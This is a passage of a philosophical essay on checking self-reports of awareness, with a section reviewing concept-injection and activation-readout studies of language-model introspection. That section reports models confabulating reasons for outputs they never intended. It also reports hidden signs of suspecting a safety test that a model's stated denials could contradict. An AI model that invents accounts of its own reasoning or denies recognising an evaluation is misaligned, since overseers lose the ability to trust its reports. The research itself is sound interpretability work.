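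He applies this reasoning to people who report no visual experience when they imagine things, a condition called aphantasia. Several experiments support their reports. When people imagine one of two grids and are then shown a different grid in each eye, they are usually more likely to see the imagined one first, but Keogh and Pearson found almost no such effect in people with aphantasia. The same group found that skin conductance, which rises with fear, rose less than usual when people with aphantasia read frightening stories, although they reacted normally to frightening pictures. Their pupils also did not respond to the brightness of imagined objects. If somebody claimed to have vivid imagery but showed none of these effects, and the experiments seemed sound, the best explanation might be that the person was mistaken.

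The evidence is mixed. People who imagine rotating an object usually take longer the further they have to turn it, and Pounder and colleagues found the same pattern in people who reported little imagery.

Reports from people who deny having imagery but show all its effects are harder to interpret. These people might have conscious imagery without realising it, or their imagery might be unconscious. Mckilliam suggests looking for a separate group of people who have only unconscious imagery, and who differ from everybody else in their psychology and brains. If researchers search thoroughly and find no such group, he would conclude that people who deny having imagery but show its effects are wrong about their own experience. If researchers do find one, Block's methodological puzzle remains, because the distinctive feature of the group's brains might prevent their imagery from being conscious,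 or might only prevent them from reporting it.

### Markers, and more than one cluster

The same approach might work for creatures that can't report anything. In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (2025), Mckilliam lists abilities that seem to accompany reported experience in humans. One is resisting a response that an earlier stimulus has primed, as in the "frigid" test. Another is quickly realising that a learned pattern no longer holds. He thinks it would be strong evidence that fish have experiences if they had these abilities and, like people, lost them when a second stimulus masked the first.

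Several markers are better evidence than one, for the same reason that the staff learned more from three measures than from one. They also have the same weakness, since something other than experience might explain why they occur together. For example, a strong stimulus is easier to notice and easier to learn from, so noticing and learning could occur together even if neither depended on the other. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Schwitzgebel writes that a forthcoming paper by Michel convincingly challenges the assumptions behind marker arguments, including the argument that animals must be conscious if they can learn to blink after a gap. But he disputes what Michel and Hakwan Lau say about signal strength.

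Mckilliam himself worries that several overlapping clusters of abilities may exist, with different mechanisms behind them. He compares this to Newton's method, a way of solving equations by improving a guess step by step. The equation $x^2=1$ has two solutions, 1 and −1. Starting from 0.5, the method gives 1.25, then 1.025, and closes in on 1, but starting from −0.5, it closes in on −1. Similarly, researchers who trust reports more might end up with mechanisms of access or self-monitoring, while those who trust performance more might end up with perceptual processing. Both groups could correct their methods carefully at every step and move no closer to agreement.

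### Irvine's objection

The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine (2011) argues in *Consciousness Science* that scientists should stop using the concept of consciousness. Researchers measure it in so many different ways, and draw the boundaries of its mechanisms so loosely, that she doubts the word refers to any scientific kind. She thinks the real phenomena behind this research belong to the ordinary cognitive sciences.

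Irvine's discussion of "perceptual defence" shows how much a report depends on its circumstances. In experiments from the 1940s, people were worse at reading back swear words than neutral words shown under the same conditions. Psychologists first thought that people had perceived the swear words unconsciously and repressed them. Later theorists gave the simpler explanation that people wanted to be surer before they said a swear word aloud. So if the staff find that Ann's hit rate is 90%, they have measured it only for this tone and these instructions. It might be much lower if a false "yes" would embarrass her.

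Irvine's conclusion would be a serious problem for Shea and Mckilliam, who need a single kind to extend their results from clear cases to doubtful ones. It would be less of a problem for the reliability premise. "Weed" doesn't name a botanical kind, but a gardener who says there are weeds in the lettuce is usually right. Ann could likewise be right about the tone even if "aware" covered several different states. But the staff would then have to say which of these states they meant before they could calculate her hit rate.

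### Assumptions made in advance

All of these methods rely on assumptions that their users haven't tested. Michel relies on his two principles, the latent class calculation assumes that errors are independent, and Mckilliam assumes that experience belongs to the mechanism that best explains the data. Balmer objects to assumptions of this kind in his thesis, arguing that a priori assumptions undermine the prospect of a scientific approach to consciousness.

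That isn't a sufficient objection, because experimenters also assumed that a bucket of water has only one temperature before they had an instrument to measure it. The important question is whether a false assumption would eventually produce conflicting measurements. If somebody had wrongly assumed that alcohol expands steadily with heat, their thermometer's readings would have differed from those of air or mercury thermometers. The assumption of independent errors is fairly similar, since a fourth measure could show that it was wrong.

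The assumption that experience requires access is harder to test. Two laboratories could disagree about it and still predict the same words, bets and brain activity from Ann. Shea's clusters might eventually support one side, but researchers would first have to agree on what the clusters meant. Even that agreement might not settle the matter. Mckilliam notes in the paper on explanation that researchers might agree only because they had the same training and went to the same conferences.

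As before, the disagreement mainly affects how the staff should interpret Ann's "no". Given the error rates they have calculated, the probability that she is aware after a "no" is 0.1 if experience requires access. If it doesn't, and she is aware on half of the occasions without access, the probability is 0.55. After a "yes", it is 0.9 in the first case and 0.95 in the second.

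## Experiments that compare reports with known internal states

The laboratory has to estimate Ann's error rates because it can't check her reports against a known internal state. In some experiments researchers can make this check, because they arranged the state that a person reports on or can find out about it without asking the person. But the claims they can check this way usually differ from Ann's, so finding that such a claim is wrong doesn't necessarily count against "I am aware of a faint tone".

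### Reasons and choices

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked passers-by which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% chose the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it might have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

Position clearly influenced the group, so some of these denials must have been false, although the experimenters couldn't tell which. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson use this and many similar experiments to argue that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgements. They think people look for a plausible cause, much as they would when explaining a stranger's behaviour. In several of the experiments, people who had only read a description of the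 situation gave the same explanations as those who had been in it.

Experiments of this kind can refute a claim such as "I chose them for the knit", but they don't affect Ann's claim. Nisbett and Wilson didn't think otherwise. They accepted that people know what they are attending to and what sensations they are having, and the people in the shop did see four pairs of stockings.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether people know what they have chosen. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and, on some rounds, asked for reasons. On three of the 15 rounds, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed 13% of the switches at the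 time. Including people who mentioned a suspicion later raised the total to no more than 26%. One man explained his choice by saying he liked earrings, but the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any.

This failure, called choice blindness, shows that people can be wrong about whether something is what they chose, and about why they chose it. But the man did see the earrings. Like Dretske's woman looking at the seventh rock, he was aware of them without being aware that they were new. So choice blindness counts against reports that compare the present with the past. It would be more relevant to Ann if she had to say whether this tone was fainter than the last one.

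### Blindsight and cautious answers

Reports in blindsight are about seeing, which brings them closer to Ann's. People with damage to the primary visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their visual field, but some can guess quite accurately what is there. In *Post-Decision Wagering Objectively Measures Awareness* (2007), Navindra Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey asked a patient, G.Y., whether a faint pattern was present in his blind field. He was right on 141 of 200 trials, or about 70%. He also bet on each answer, but placed the larger bet on only 48% of the correct ones.

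G.Y.'s accuracy shows that visual information influenced his decisions. On the usual interpretation, his vision was unconscious and he was right to deny seeing anything. But the same accuracy would be evidence against his denial if people can guess that well only when they have some dim experience of what is there.

Phillips defends a view of the second kind in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021). He argues that the patients' remaining vision is conscious but so poor that they are reluctant to say they see anything. An invented example shows how much difference caution can make. Suppose a flash of light raises a noisy signal in a patient's visual system, and that $d'$, the measure of how well he can tell a flash from no flash, is 1.8. If he has to say which of two moments contained the flash, he can pick the one with the stronger signal and be right about 90% of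 the time:

$$\Phi\left(\frac{1.8}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.90$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Now suppose the experimenter presents one moment at a time and asks whether he saw anything. If he is so cautious that he says "yes" to only one in a thousand moments without a flash, he will say "yes" to only about 10% of the flashes:

$$\Phi(1.8-3.09)\approx 0.10$$

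So a patient can deny seeing nine out of ten flashes and still do very well when he has to choose, even though both answers draw on the same signal. His "yes" is excellent evidence of a flash, because he says it a hundred times as often when there was one as when there wasn't, but his "no" is almost no evidence either way.

Some findings support Phillips. In *Seeing Without Seeing?* (2008), Morten Overgaard and colleagues had a patient rate how clear each experience was on a four-point scale instead of answering yes or no, and higher ratings went with better accuracy. Other findings are harder for him to explain. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey (1997) found that G.Y. was more sensitive when he had to choose than when he said yes or no, even after correcting for caution. The two kinds of answer may have drawn on different information, or G.Y.'s standard for saying "yes" may have drifted during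 the session, which would make him look less sensitive than he was.

### Schwitzgebel and Bayne

Schwitzgebel's *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008) includes a playing-card test in its case against introspection. A person looks at a point straight ahead, holds the card out to one side, and slowly moves it towards the centre. Most people are surprised by how close to the centre it has to come before they can tell its suit, because they had supposed that they saw a much wider area clearly.

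The test could refute the claim "I see everything in front of me clearly" only if seeing something clearly means being able to say what it is. Someone who thinks we can experience more than we can report could reply that the card looked clear all along, but the viewer was never able to report its details.

In *Introspective Insecurity* (2015), the philosopher Tim Bayne objects that Schwitzgebel has chosen difficult cases. He thinks that some introspective judgements are secure, and tentatively suggests that this is because they are "scaffolded", meaning that they rely on judgements about the world. If you are disposed to judge that there is a tomato in front of you, you can easily judge that you have an experience as of a tomato. Other judgements have no such support, including the disputed ones about what conscious thought feels like.

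Ann's report is scaffolded, since she can rely on her judgement that there is a tone in the room. Schwitzgebel also grants that some experiences are so obvious that it would be hard to be wrong about them, so the two needn't disagree about a loud tone. A faint tone is harder because Ann may be unsure whether there is one at all, which would weaken the scaffolding.

### Injecting a concept into a language model

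In the human experiments, researchers couldn't put a chosen thought into a person's head and see whether the person reported it, but they can do something similar with a language model. The model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them through a series of layers until it can predict the next word. Researchers can read and alter all the activations.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this to test the Claude models made by his employer, Anthropic, which first published the study online in October 2025. To obtain a pattern for "bread", for example, he recorded a model's activations in response to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added this pattern, $v$, to the activations $h$ in one layer during a different conversation:

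$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He counted a response as a success only if it was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and claimed to detect something before naming the concept. Without the last condition, a model could work out the answer from what it had already written. In one response, the model denied any injection, then mentioned "amphitheaters" for no reason, remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injection.

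At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. If half of all trials contain an injection and the true false-alarm rate is no more than 3%, a "yes" raises the probability of an injection from 50% to at least 87%. Any other answer lowers it only to about 45%. In one case where the injected concept was "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

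Lindsey tested several less interesting explanations:

- The injection might make the model say yes to everything. But the same injections did not produce more affirmative answers to unrelated questions that call for a "no".
- The model might say yes because this gives it an excuse to mention bread. Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.
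- The model might mistake the injection for text. When Lindsey injected a concept while the model was reading an unrelated sentence, it could often name the concept when asked for its "thought" and copy out the sentence when asked to do that.

The result depends heavily on the question. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers seemed to reflect awareness of the injected concept.

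Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He made the model answer with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said that the word was an accident. But if he injected the concept of bread into the model's activations at a point before the answer, the model was more likely to say that it had meant the word, and it sometimes invented a reason. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting the right one after the answer, did not have this effect. So the claim "I meant to say that" depended partly on an earlier internal state, and Lindsey could make the model claim an intention it had never formed.

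In both experiments, the model makes claims about its own states. Ann's claim is about a tone in the room, while a report of an injected thought is a claim of inner awareness, or awareness of one's own mental state. Concept injection could therefore refute a model's claim "I notice a thought about bread", but not its claim to be aware of the text in front of it.

### What the models detect

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. When they injected concepts at the best layer, Qwen claimed to detect something on 54% of the trials they could score, and Llama on 32%. Neither model claimed to detect anything on the control trials, though there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Even at the best layers, Qwen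 named the right concept only 14% of the time, and Llama 13%.

The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd without detecting what it is. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it claimed detection about as often as before, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. This suggests that the right word usually comes from the injection's continuing effect on the output. The researchers compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, with a real signal that something has happened and an invented story about what it was.

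Their controls also suggest that some of the yes answers mean very little. At one setting, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it detected a feeling of having hands, and 16% of the time when asked about Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to answer yes when asked whether another model had received an injection as when asked about itself. At the settings Lederman and Mahowald rely on, it still answered yes more often about its own injections, so they think a real effect remains.

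In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind the effect in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey is a coauthor, so this isn't an independent check on his work. They found that components in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later components that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends largely on different mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding.

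They also found that training strongly affects how a model answers. Before the training that turned it into an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, so its claims provided no evidence of an injection. The finished assistant detected 10.8% of injections at one strength and raised no false alarms. When the researchers removed the pattern of activity that makes it refuse requests, it detected 63.8% of injections, with 7.3% false alarms. The finished assistant thus resembles Phillips's cautious patient, because it often answers "no" when information about the injection is present and could have produced a "yes".

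Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models detect injections specifically. In Lindsey's trials, every injection put the model in an unusual state, so it could have scored just as well by detecting that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which they insisted in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Gemma claimed an injection on 48.5% of these trials, but on only 10.9% of the trials that had one. If the three kinds of trial (injection, obsessive prompt and neither) were equally common, a claim of injection from Gemma would lower the probability that there was one from 33% to 18%.

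That comparison is a bit unfair because Gemma could answer only "injection" or "nothing", and neither describes an obsessive prompt. Singh and colleagues therefore also allowed a third answer. With one version of the question, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers, in per cent:

| Type of trial | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injection | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
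| Obsessive prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

The answer "injection" is still more than twice as common after an injection as after an obsessive prompt. But much of this difference arises because the model reports something unusual less often after the prompts. Of the reports it does make, 52% name an injection after a real one, compared with 38% after an obsessive prompt. These are the best results from a search over many layers and strengths, and with another version of the question, the model did about as well as guessing. So a "yes" may be decent evidence that something is unusual, but it is weak evidence of what the unusual thing is.

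Other results vary with the wording. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek, Douglas and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities that models assign to possible answers, which can reveal signs of detection missing from the model's chosen answer. They report that a document about introspection improved Qwen-32B's accuracy but reduced Llama-70B's from 75.2% to 37.9%.

Singh and colleagues raise a further objection, which better controls wouldn't answer. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number in the network gets too large could be highly accurate without anything in the network representing its own states as states. They compare this rule to the bimetallic strip in a thermostat, which bends reliably with temperature but needn't represent temperature to anything. So even a model that passed their test might not be monitoring itself.

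Their paper gives more credit to a 2025 study by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, which tested whether language models can report what causes their choices, the question Nisbett and Wilson asked about people. Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, to choose between things such as flats or refrigerators. They gave each feature a random weight and never told the models the weights. When they asked each model how much the features mattered to it, the answers correlated with the weights behind its choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the training could not guess the weights. A stranger could not work out random weights from what sounds plausible, so the trained models seem to do something that the people in the shop could not. But they may have learned a fact about themselves during training, rather than observing how they made each decision.

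### Reading what a model is ready to say

Researchers can also compare a report with what a model was ready to say but didn't. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change in the activations at one layer $\ell$ affects the activations at the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. They average this effect over many texts and over all later positions in each text:

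$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Here $t$ is the position of the word where the change occurs, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The researchers average to find what a state generally disposes the model to say, rather than what it happens to cause in one conversation. For any state of the model, the method gives a ranked list of words. In one example, researchers told a model not to think about something, and the word "damn" appeared on the list when the model failed.

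This could refute some denials. During safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared on the list when the model had not written that anything was fake. If the model then denied suspecting a test, the list would be evidence against that denial.

Gurnee and colleagues think the states they find work partly like the global workspace in theories of the brain. The model uses them for both reasoning and speech. When Anthropic researchers blocked these states, Claude still conversed normally but lost what the company calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, examined the work before it was finished, and their questions led to some of the later changes (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026).

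The method selects states by their tendency to produce words, so it is a good way to study access consciousness. It would probably miss any experience that a model could not report. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of these states involve subjective experience.

### Learning to talk about awareness from text

Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people describing their thoughts and feelings. A model trained to continue such text will learn to write "I am aware of a faint tone" in suitable places, whether or not it is ever aware of anything. Lindsey remarks that the training data give models a playbook for acting as if they introspect. In Ann's terms, the model's hit rate and false-alarm rate may both be high, and if they are equal, its reports can't confirm that it is aware of what it describes.

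Companies then train the models further in how to talk about themselves. The change in Gemma after the researchers removed its refusals suggests that some of this training teaches a model to deny having thoughts, even when it has information that would support a "yes". Its denials in ordinary conversation are therefore also weak evidence.

People also learn the word "aware" from others. But Ann has a brain much like those of the people who invented such words, and they could not have learned them from earlier text. The best explanation of why they used these words may well involve awareness. For a language model, we already know of another explanation, which is that its makers trained it to imitate people.

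Concept injection avoids part of this problem. The prompt is the same with and without an injection, so the model can't use what it learned from its training text to work out which kind of trial it is in. That text alone therefore can't explain why Opus 4.1 reported an injection on some injection trials and on none of the control trials. But this reasoning applies only to the parts of the answer that vary with the injection. When Lindsey injected "constellations", the model wrote that it felt "a sudden awareness" of them. The experiment confirms that the model detected something and named it correctly, but not that the detection felt sudden or felt like anything. Lindsey warns that such details may be invented.

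Researchers can also train models to detect injections. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a small model that learned to report injections and could name concepts that were not used in that training. Singh and colleagues cite another trained model that detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. These models are impressive instruments, but like a thermometer, they are accurate because people built them to be.

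Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed in 2017 that researchers keep an artificial system away from human writing about consciousness and see whether it comes up with such ideas by itself. That would remove the confound but be very hard to do with a model that needs so much text. It also wouldn't satisfy Alexander, who argued that creatures without experience would start talking about the redness of red anyway.

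### The premise about experience

Researchers who inject a state into a language model know when it is present, so they can count hits and false alarms without the hidden-variable calculation that Ann's laboratory needed. They can then find out whether the model's reports track an internal representation. But they control only the representation and cannot separately control whether the model is aware of anything.

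To conclude that a model is phenomenally conscious of a thought about bread, we need a further premise that any system in a certain kind of internal state is phenomenally conscious of what that state represents. The conclusion depends on which kind of state we choose. If representing bread is enough, the model is conscious of it on every trial with a successful injection, even when it denies detecting anything. If the representation also has to be available for reasoning and report, the model is conscious of it on fewer trials. Some philosophers hold that a state is conscious only if the system represents itself as having it. On their view, we can't yet say that the model is conscious of bread on any trial, because, as Singh and colleagues argue, a simple detector could produce the same answers. If consciousness requires a living brain, the model isn't conscious of bread on any trial.

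More injection trials can't show which version is right, because every version is compatible with the same answers from the model. Lindsey accordingly says that his results might be evidence of access consciousness but do not bear directly on phenomenal consciousness. Ann's observers also need a premise of this kind. But the technician who sat in Ann's chair has a brain like Ann's and can notice that she herself hears the tone when her brain responds to it, whereas no one can take the language model's place to make the same check.

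## Awareness as a direct relation to its object

The technician who sits in Ann's chair notices that she hears the tone. Direct realists such as Dretske hold that to be aware of the tone is to stand in a relation to the tone itself, the sound that comes out of the loudspeaker. They reject the picture that the intermediary premise relies on, in which the technician looks inward and finds a private copy of the tone that nobody else could find in her brain. Indirect realists agree that there is a tone in the room, but they think Ann is aware of it only by being aware of something in her own mind, which philosophers have called an idea, an impression or a sense datum.

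### The argument from illusion and hallucination

People came to believe in inner objects mainly because of cases in which perception goes wrong. A straight stick looks bent when half of it is under water, although nothing there is bent. Macbeth sees a dagger where there is no dagger. Suppose that the loudspeaker is silent one day, but Ann has an experience just like the one she has when it plays. The argument then runs:

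1. Ann seems to hear something faint and high-pitched.
2. Whenever someone seems to perceive something with a certain quality, she is aware of something that really has that quality.
3. Nothing physical near Ann is faint and high-pitched.
4. So she is aware of something mental that is faint and high-pitched.
5. Experiences that are exactly alike for the subject are awareness of the same kind of thing.
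6. So when the loudspeaker does play, Ann is again aware of something mental, and she is aware of the tone only through it.

Direct realists usually deny step 2, which turns "there seems to be" into "there is". A weather forecast can represent a storm on Friday without containing a storm, even if none comes. Ann's auditory system could likewise represent a tone without containing anything faint or high-pitched.

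Other direct realists, called disjunctivists, deny step 5. A real banknote isn't a forgery just because a perfect forgery looks the same. *No Spindly Brown Grass* quotes Dretske's remark that hallucinated cookies can look exactly like real ones, so vision alone can't distinguish real cookies from mental figments. Even if he is right about what people can tell by looking, someone who looks into a full jar may still see cookies.

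### Causes of awareness and objects of awareness

Another argument for the inner object starts from physiology. The sound moves Ann's eardrum, and her inner ear turns the movement into nerve signals, which reach her auditory cortex. Since her experience depends on what happens there, one might conclude that this is what she is really aware of.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Light from the sun takes about eight minutes to reach us, but we see the sun, not the light just in front of our eyes. A person who reads with glasses sees the page through them without looking at the lenses. Werning (2003), in *On the Possibility of Self-Awareness*, makes the point about inner states generally. Some of them may cause a person's perception, but she isn't aware of them and can't use them as premises to infer what is in front of her.

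Many items come between the tone and Ann's report, if "between" only means that they are causes. But the record includes all of them, and the causal chain gives no reason to believe in any others.

### Transparency

Direct realists also appeal to what people find when they attend to their experience. Gilbert Harman predicts that anyone who looks at a tree and tries to attend to features of the visual experience will find only features of the tree. G. E. Moore had observed in 1903 that when people try to attend to the sensation of blue, they seem to look through it and see only the blue. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience. If Ann tries to attend to her hearing, she finds a pitch, a loudness and a direction, which all seem to belong to the tone.

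If Ann were aware of an inner tone, we would expect attention to reveal it. An indirect realist can reply that attention does reveal it, and that Ann mistakes it for something in the room. Harman himself allows that people might be aware of features of their experience without being aware of them *as* features of their experience. In *Transitivity and Transparency*, Gottlieb (2016) points out that this view would make ordinary experience massively mistaken, and he thinks we should accept it only for strong reasons. The argument from hallucination was supposed to provide such a reason, and it depends on step 2.

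Philosophers disagree about how far transparency extends. Critics cite blurred vision, bodily sensations, and the spots of light people see when they press on their closed eyes. Someone who takes off her glasses doesn't think the page has become blurred, so the blur seems to belong to her seeing. Defenders of Harman's view can answer that her eyes now give her less information about where the edges of the letters are. Spots of light are harder for them to explain, and so is a faint ringing in the ears, which Ann might confuse with the tone.

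### Is a conscious experience one that the subject is aware of?

Transparency seems to conflict with another claim that many philosophers find obvious. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, call it the transitivity principle: a mental state is conscious only if its subject is "appropriately aware" of being in it. If someone said she was in pain but wholly unaware of it, we would hardly call her pain conscious. The word "appropriately" is there because if a friend told you that you were jealous, you would be aware of your jealousy, but it might still not be conscious. The awareness has to seem direct, as if it involved no inference or observation.

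On Rosenthal's theory, Ann's hearing is conscious because she also has a thought that she is hearing a faint tone. This higher-order thought is usually unconscious. If it had to be conscious, she would need a third state directed at it, then a fourth, and so on. Other higher-order theorists, including David Armstrong and William Lycan, speak instead of an inner perception that monitors the mind. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that such a perception would have no sense organ or sensory qualities of its own.

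Critics ask why awareness of a mental state should make it conscious when awareness of a rock doesn't make the rock conscious. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that the higher-order thought represents Ann as being in a certain state, and a rock isn't a state she can be in. She could think that her liver was metabolising bilirubin, but events in people's livers don't spontaneously trigger such thoughts. This explains why rocks and livers are exceptions, but does little to explain how one unconscious state could make another feel like something.

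First-order theorists, including Dretske, reject the transitivity principle. Gottlieb cites Dretske's phrase that conscious states are states we are conscious *with*, and we needn't be conscious *of* them. On this view, Ann's hearing is conscious because it makes her aware of the tone.

Gottlieb argues that no reading of "aware in some way" both makes the transitivity principle consistent with transparency and gives us a reason to accept a higher-order theory. Rosenthal has a fairly good reply, that we wouldn't notice an unconscious thought by attending, but it means he can't cite attention as evidence for the thought either. Weisberg and Rosenthal accept this and treat higher-order states as theoretical posits.

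Silins (2026), in *The Lamp that Illuminates Itself*, keeps both awareness and transitivity but reverses the explanation. He agrees that people are aware of all their conscious states, but thinks they are aware of them because the states are conscious. He takes the image of a lamp that lights itself from Buddhist philosophers such as Dharmakīrti. On this view, Ann's hearing would itself be her awareness of hearing.

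None of this supports the intermediary premise. A higher-order thought is about Ann's hearing, and she doesn't hear the tone by inspecting that thought. If the thought is a brain state, it is also in the record. But a first-order theorist would tell her observers to look for the right kind of response to the tone, while Rosenthal would tell them to also look for a state that represents Ann as hearing it.

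### The argument from memory

Both sides claim that introspection supports them, so Giustina, in *A Defense of Inner Awareness*, looks for an argument that doesn't depend on it. Hers goes back to Dignāga, a Buddhist philosopher of the fifth and sixth centuries, and Uriah Kriegel has recently revived it. In outline:

1. A person can episodically remember an event only if she was aware of it when it happened.
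2. For any conscious experience that a normal adult has, she could episodically remember it later.
3. So a normal adult is aware of each of her conscious experiences when it happens.

Episodic memory is recollection of an event in one's own past. Giustina can remember that the French Revolution occurred in 1789, but she can't recollect the Revolution itself. Similarly, police reconstructing a car crash ask witnesses because only people who experienced the crash can recollect it. In support of premise 2, Giustina says that witnesses can recall both the bang and how it sounded to them, even if all their attention was on the cars. People forget most of their experiences, but Giustina thinks they could have remembered any of them.

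Stoljar (2023), in *Is there a persuasive argument for an inner awareness theory of consciousness?*, reviews the main arguments for inner awareness and finds none of them persuasive. On memory, he considers a man who remembers that he saw the blue sky yesterday, although he was too busy to notice that he was seeing it. A defender of inner awareness would say that the man must have been aware of seeing the sky. Stoljar says that the man only had to be aware of the sky. Today the man is perceptually aware of the sky as having been blue yesterday, and this is how he knows that he saw it.

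Giustina has two main replies. The first is that people can perceive only what is present, so "perceptual awareness" of yesterday's sky is either impossible or another name for remembering it, which is what needed explaining. The second is that Stoljar has changed the subject, because he discusses how someone knows a fact about their own past, while her argument is about recollecting an event.

The replies work against Stoljar's version, but premise 1 is less secure than the police example suggests. A crash is an event outside the witness, so she has to perceive it to remember it. But she took part in the hearing of the bang simply by hearing it, and a first-order theorist can say that the hearing left a trace in her memory without her also being aware of the hearing. What she recalls as "how it sounded to me" may be how loud the bang was from where she stood. Premise 1 is obvious for things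 one witnesses, but the dispute is about whether one witnesses one's own experiences.

Giustina's *Nature Does Not Yet Say No to Inner Awareness* defends a second argument, from attention. Suppose you have felt slightly melancholy for an hour while you worked. You can attend to the feeling just by shifting your attention. Most people would have to travel to India before they could attend to the Taj Mahal. She argues that the best explanation of this difference is that you were already aware of the melancholy.

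Stoljar objected that "possible to attend" is ambiguous. He can attend to whatever is in his pocket, in the sense that he could find out what it is, but he isn't aware of it now. Giustina answers that Stoljar would first have to put his hand in the pocket, whereas attending to the melancholy requires no such step. Giustina and Kriegel (2024), in *Inner awareness*, develop an argument of this kind around a "mere shift of attention".

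An example from Weisberg and Rosenthal casts doubt on this. They ask whether you can feel your left foot. Most people can as soon as they read the question, but perhaps the feeling wasn't conscious a moment earlier. If shifting attention to something can make people aware of it, their ability to do so doesn't show that they were already aware. Harman would add that nobody shifts attention from the tone to their hearing of it. That is plausible for the tone but less so for the melancholy, which doesn't seem to be a feature of anything in the room.

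### What Ann's observers could check

Suppose the direct realists are right about the tone. Ann's claim then has at least three parts that other people can investigate:

- The tone: was the loudspeaker playing?
- The causal link: did the sound reach her auditory system and affect it? If a stray electrical stimulus in her cortex happened to give her the experience of a tone while the real one was playing, she didn't hear the real one.
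- Her discriminations: does anything in her behaviour or her brain change when the staff turn the tone off, raise its pitch or move the loudspeaker?

Finding that the loudspeaker was silent refutes her claim even in the strong sense, because nobody is aware of a tone in the room if there isn't one. Finding that her earplugs blocked the sound completely also refutes it. If she can't tell the tone from silence in any way, the claim is at least very improbable.

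These checks require observers to look at more than her brain. Her brain might be in exactly the same state on two occasions, once because the tone was playing and once because of the stray stimulus. On the relational view, her claim is true only when the tone was playing, so a brain scan can't confirm or refute it without a record of what the loudspeaker played.

Looking at the loudspeaker also helps with calibration. In the original experiment it always played. Let the staff now leave it silent on some occasions without telling her. Any "yes" on those occasions is false as a claim about a tone in the room, so they can simply count the mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that she says "yes" on 10% of the silent occasions and on 50% of the others. If she is just as likely to say "yes" when the tone plays but she isn't aware of it as when there is silence, then

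$$0.5=ph+0.1(1-p)$$

where $p$ is how often she is aware of the tone when it plays and $h$ is her hit rate. Many pairs of values fit. But $h$ can't be more than 1, so $p$ must be at least 0.44, and the proportion of her "yes" answers to real tones that are true is

$$P(A\mid R)=\frac{ph}{0.5}=0.8+0.2p\ \ge\ 0.89$$

Without measuring her awareness, the staff have learned that at least 89% of these answers are true. They can also reject the earlier suggestions that her false-alarm rate was 40% or 50%.

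The weak point is the assumption that an unheard tone is no more likely than silence to prompt a "yes". The blindsight patient G.Y. guessed well about patterns that he said he couldn't see. If he was right that he couldn't see them, a stimulus can influence someone's answers without awareness, and the same might happen to Ann. She could then pass all three checks without being aware of the tone. Her zombie twin would pass them too, since the sound reaches the twin's ears and changes her behavior. So observers who accept the relational view still need to know which causal relations to a tone amount to awareness of it.

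### When there is no tone

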